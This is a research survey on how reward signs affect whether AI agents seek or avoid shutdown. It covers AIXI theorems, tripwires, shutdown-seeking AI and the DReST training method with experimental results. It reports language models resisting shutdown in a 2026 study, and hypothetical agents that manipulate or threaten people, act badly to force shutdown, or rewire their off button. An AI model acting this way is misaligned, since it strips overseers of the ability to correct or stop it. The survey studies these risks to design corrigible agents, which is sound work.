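Theorem 8 covers bounded rewards that are always negative. If at least one action leads to certain, immediate death, the agent will take such an action, because death is still worth 0 and any action that might let the agent survive has a negative expected return.

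If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the designer subtracts 1 from each, the new rewards lie between −1 and 0, and death changes from the worst possible outcome to the best. The table shows this for an agent with γ = 0.99 that can live well, live badly or die at once.

| Choice | Original rewards | −1 while alive | −1 after death as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on 0.7 per step | 70 | −30 | −30 |
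| Live on 0.2 per step | 20 | −80 | −80 |
| Die at once | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the last column, the designer has added an explicit death state with a reward of −1. This restores the original order, just as applying the constant after the episode ended did in the two-exit maze. Martin and colleagues point out that death's value stays at 0 unless the designer sets it this way.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" shows that adding a constant to every reward can turn an agent that seeks death into one that avoids it. The paper attributes this reversal to the use of semimeasures, but its Theorem 5 shows that an ordinary probability model behaves the same way if it contains a death state whose reward stays at 0.

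The theorems are also narrower than the paper's abstract, which calls the agent with positive rewards "dogmatically self-preserving". They cover only death that is certain and immediate. Suppose the agent in the table could either receive a reward of 0.2 per step or take a gamble with a 10% chance of immediate death and a 90% chance of receiving 0.7 per step. With the original rewards, the gamble is worth 63 and the safe option is worth 20, so the agent should risk death. Theorem 8 also requires every reward to be below 0. If the range includes 0, an agent that can collect 0 forever has no reason to prefer death.

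### What a surviving agent learns

AIXI isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to estimate how likely it is to die. It can learn only from steps it survives, and each of those makes a dangerous environment look less likely. If it starts by giving equal weight to an environment with a 10% chance of death per step and an otherwise identical safe one, the dangerous environment's weight falls to about 11% after it survives 20 steps and about 0.5% after 50. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to 0, even if the true chance doesn't.

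An agent may still believe that actions it has not tried would kill it. For example, suppose an agent can either stay on safe ground or jump off a cliff. If it never jumps, it learns nothing about what jumping would do, so it has no reason to conclude that it is immortal.

### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system once it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires need a rule defining what the system must not do, and an intelligent enough system might find a way around it. An agent with only negative rewards would have its own incentive to stop, so once it was competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so instead of continuing to improve its abilities.

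The agent could still be useful until it is able to end its existence, because before then, shifting every reward by the same constant doesn't change which policy is best. But the tripwire works only if the agent learns how to destroy itself before it becomes dangerous in other ways, and the theorems don't guarantee this order.

If the agent can end itself from the start, it does no work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, which is a more serious problem. An agent whose only goal is to end its existence has no reason to choose a method that avoids harming the people around it. Martin and colleagues say that providing a relatively safe method is a significant design challenge, and they offer the tripwire only as a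 tentative idea.

### Shutdown as the only goal

Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea further in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They propose giving an AI system the single final goal of shutting down, and placing obstacles in its way that people remove after it has done useful work. For example, designers who worry about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that opens with a cryptographic code. A system that can't break the code has to complete tasks to get access. If it learns to hack, it will use that skill to open the safe and switch itself off.

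They see several advantages in this goal. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and designers can reward it directly by putting a button in the training environment. The goal also gives the system less reason to keep gathering resources. A system whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may go on making and counting them, whereas a system that has shut down can't do anything more.

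Rewarding a system for pressing its shutdown button may teach it to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It could then disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so that it can keep pressing. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards of the kind Martin and colleagues studied might help, because they build the preference for shutdown into the reward on every step.

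Soares and colleagues raised the main objection in a 2015 paper on corrigibility, warning that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) adds that it might behave badly on purpose, or do serious harm while making sure nobody could ever switch it on again.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is a problem with the obstacles, which designers can correct. If a system meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off, it still shuts down, and the designers can change the next version. They also propose a slow shutdown, in which people cut a misbehaving system's computing power until it can do almost nothing, then wait some time before switching it off completely.

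A slow shutdown can make misbehaviour worth less to a system than doing its assigned work. Suppose complete shutdown gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.99, and the work takes 100 steps. Shutting down on the last of those steps is worth about 0.37 at the start. Frightening people into switching the system off on step 10 is worth about 0.91, but if misbehaviour leads to a slow shutdown that finishes on step 210, it is worth only about 0.12.

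This reply is reasonable for disturbing images, but it works only if the first failure is small enough to recover from. It also assumes that people can keep a misbehaving system running at low power. A capable system might prevent this by threatening something that only an immediate shutdown would stop. Goldstein and Robinson argue that a decisive objection would have to show that effective obstacles are impossible to build, though they are open to that possibility for superintelligent systems.

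They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only to test the development process, and then giving the deployed systems other goals. The deployed systems would have no reason to provoke a shutdown, but they would also lack the tripwire.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the task of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to sacrifice something to do so.

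A per-step constant can make an agent indifferent between a short run and a long one, but a small change in either run's score removes that indifference. Suppose an agent can score 5 in a run of 50 steps or 9 in a run of 100 steps. A penalty of 0.08 per step brings both totals to 1, so the agent has no preference between the runs. If the long run's score rises to 9.5, the agent prefers the long run and has a reason to delay shutdown. If the short run's score rises to 5.5 instead, the agent prefers the short run and has a reason to hasten shutdown.

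Thornley and colleagues therefore want agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, a condition they call POST. They define an agent as preferring one option if it always chooses that option over the other, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. In the example, a POST agent would choose randomly between 50 and 100 steps and then get the best score it could in the time available. It would still choose randomly if the long run's score were raised to 9.5. No single scale of values can represent such preferences, so the agent can't simply be maximizing an expected return.

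Their training method, called DReST, puts the agent through a series of short runs, or mini-episodes, in the same environment. In their experiments the agent collects coins in a grid. In the i-th run, a coin of value v gives a reward of

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × v/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and Thornley and colleagues use 0.9.

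The first factor reduces the reward for repeating a length. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long one in all ten runs so far. In the eleventh, the factor is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for another long run and 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69 for a short one. If it has chosen each length five times, the factor is 1 for both. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

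Dividing by m also removes the advantage that a survival bonus gives long runs. With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the best totals in the earlier example become 10 for the short run and 19 for the long one. If m includes the bonus, dividing by it still gives 1 for both.

### Why random choice should not mean random resistance

Thornley and colleagues argue that choosing episode lengths at random in training wouldn't lead an agent to resist shutdown half the time outside training, where it rarely gets to choose an exact length. Its actions there only change the probabilities of different lengths, and changing them usually means giving something up, such as effort it could have spent on the task.

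Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that accepts worse results to make one episode length more likely than another to someone who freely decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it. They argue that a competent agent would never do this, and they call such an agent neutral. Concluding that a neutral agent wouldn't resist shutdown takes further assumptions, including that resistance makes the agent's results worse for at least one possible length and better for none. If resistance didn't worsen results, neutrality wouldn't rule it out. Thornley and colleagues call the argument somewhat speculative.

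### Tests in grids and language models

In Thornley and colleagues' main example, a run lasts 4 steps unless the agent presses a button that adds 4 more. The longer run lets it reach the most valuable coin. They trained ten agents with ordinary rewards and ten with DReST, then measured each agent's neutrality and usefulness. A neutrality of 1 means the agent chose both lengths equally often. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it chose.

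| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button, while the DReST agents pressed it about half the time. In another grid, the experimenters left out the division by m and varied the value of one coin. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when that coin was worth between one-tenth and ten times as much as the other. This is a loose standard, because an agent that chooses one length about 89% of the time still scores 0.5.

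In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. In grids the networks hadn't seen in training, DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality, compared with 0 for ordinary agents. They were also 11% to 17% more useful, perhaps because random choices kept them from relying too heavily on the training grids.

The language-model results in *Towards shutdownable agents* have changed since the first version. According to the update of 7 October 2026, the order of the answer options partly caused some of the earlier results. Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiments with larger models and the options in random order. They trained each model on written choices between shutdown times, then gave it a different kind of question, in which making a later shutdown more likely could be advantageous.

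In one question, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can raise the chance of the late shutdown to 75%, but its work suffers and the scores fall to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.10 to 5.50, so a model that maximizes its expected score should accept the trade. A neutral model should refuse, because its score would be lower whether the shutdown came early or late. The table gives the share of answers in which the models accepted the trade. In the low-gain questions, accepting raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

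| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Low-gain test, ordinary training | Low-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

DReST did more than make the answers more random, since randomness alone would push the shares towards 50% and two of them fell below it. The trained models still changed the shutdown time in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved their work. But all four models were far from neutral, because they gave something up to change the shutdown time in about two thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The test also measures what a model writes about an imagined shutdown, and a model that can act might behave differently.

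### The cost of not caring about length

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents trained this way give up too much. He describes a grid in which pressing the button extends a run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect two coins instead of one. An ordinary agent presses it, but a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. The measure of usefulness does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

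Thornley and colleagues chose that measure because rewarding the total number of coins would teach the agent to prefer longer runs. Their claim that the "shutdownability tax" is small means only that DReST needs little extra training, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection. Thornley has argued elsewhere that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this. In their question about the two shutdown times, neutrality lowers the expected score by 0.40 points.

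Thorstad also doubts that this sacrifice is necessary. Thornley's theorem describes an agent that weighs staying on against shutting down, but a request to shut down also gives the agent information. An agent that cares about people's wishes, or takes the request as a warning of catastrophe, may comply even though it would otherwise prefer to continue. Thornley and colleagues see POST as a backup safeguard for agents that don't care about people's wishes, so the disagreement is partly about how likely such agents are.

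### From ideal agents to trained ones

AIXI experiences nothing after its death, whereas a training episode is followed by a reset. When a simulated walker falls, the same neural network starts again a moment later. The learning algorithm counts the reward after the fall as zero, but the network may never have encountered anything like a power switch. A survival bonus can therefore teach a robot to stay upright without giving it any tendency to resist a technician who turns it off, and a penalty per token can teach a language model to be brief without making it seek shutdown.

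Many systems also stop learning before people use them. *Two notions of a goal* points out that after deployment, an agent with a training cut-off acts but no longer learns, while an agent that learns continually keeps adjusting its behaviour. Rewards can affect the first agent's behaviour after deployment only through what it learned in training.

What an agent learned in training may not determine how it acts in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent that meets a shutdown option for the first time. Suppose some reward function fits the agent's training and makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and a state the agent could keep revisiting gives another function that fits equally well. If γ is close enough to 1, this second function makes shutdown a bad choice.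 If there are many such states, most of the functions that fit would favour avoiding shutdown.

In this argument, shutdown has its own reward, so adding the same constant to every state's reward, including shutdown's, makes no difference. The conclusion depends on treating all reward functions consistent with training as equally likely. Thorstad finds this implausible because trained models apply what they learn to similar situations. He argues that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

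A more basic objection is that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably skip the task and get the reward rather than complete the task and get no reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. If a robot learned to fall because of a living penalty, it may now fall out of habit, without aiming to avoid penalties. On this view, Theorem 8 doesn't imply that a network trained on negative rewards will look for an off switch.

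Turner limits his claim to algorithms that adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment. The theorems are a better guide to algorithms that predict the rewards of possible actions and choose accordingly, as AIXI does. Even an agent trained with the algorithms Turner describes can act, in the situations it trained on, as if it wanted reward. The walkers that stood still to collect a survival bonus did what the rewards favoured, whether or not they represented reward internally. Turner's objection matters most when someone uses the sign of the training rewards to predict behaviour in situations not included in training.

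The proposals depend to different degrees on what the agent learns in training. The tripwire works only if the agent still tries to escape negative rewards when it discovers a new way to end itself. Goldstein and Robinson's system has to acquire shutdown as a goal, and they acknowledge that it might learn a different goal, such as shutting down as many times as possible. DReST only has to teach a pattern of behaviour, because Thornley and colleagues define preferences by what the agent chooses. They expect this pattern to be easier to teach than human values, because designers can easily observe how long a run lasts. The pattern still has to carry over to real shutdowns, and the language models only partly transferred it to a new kind of question.

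Experiments on existing language models suggest that other factors, such as the wording of instructions, can affect shutdown avoidance more than the level of reward does. Thorstad reviews a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested by explaining exactly how to comply. Changing the wording didn't change the models' past training, so a constant in their training rewards can't by itself explain why they resisted in one case and complied in the other.
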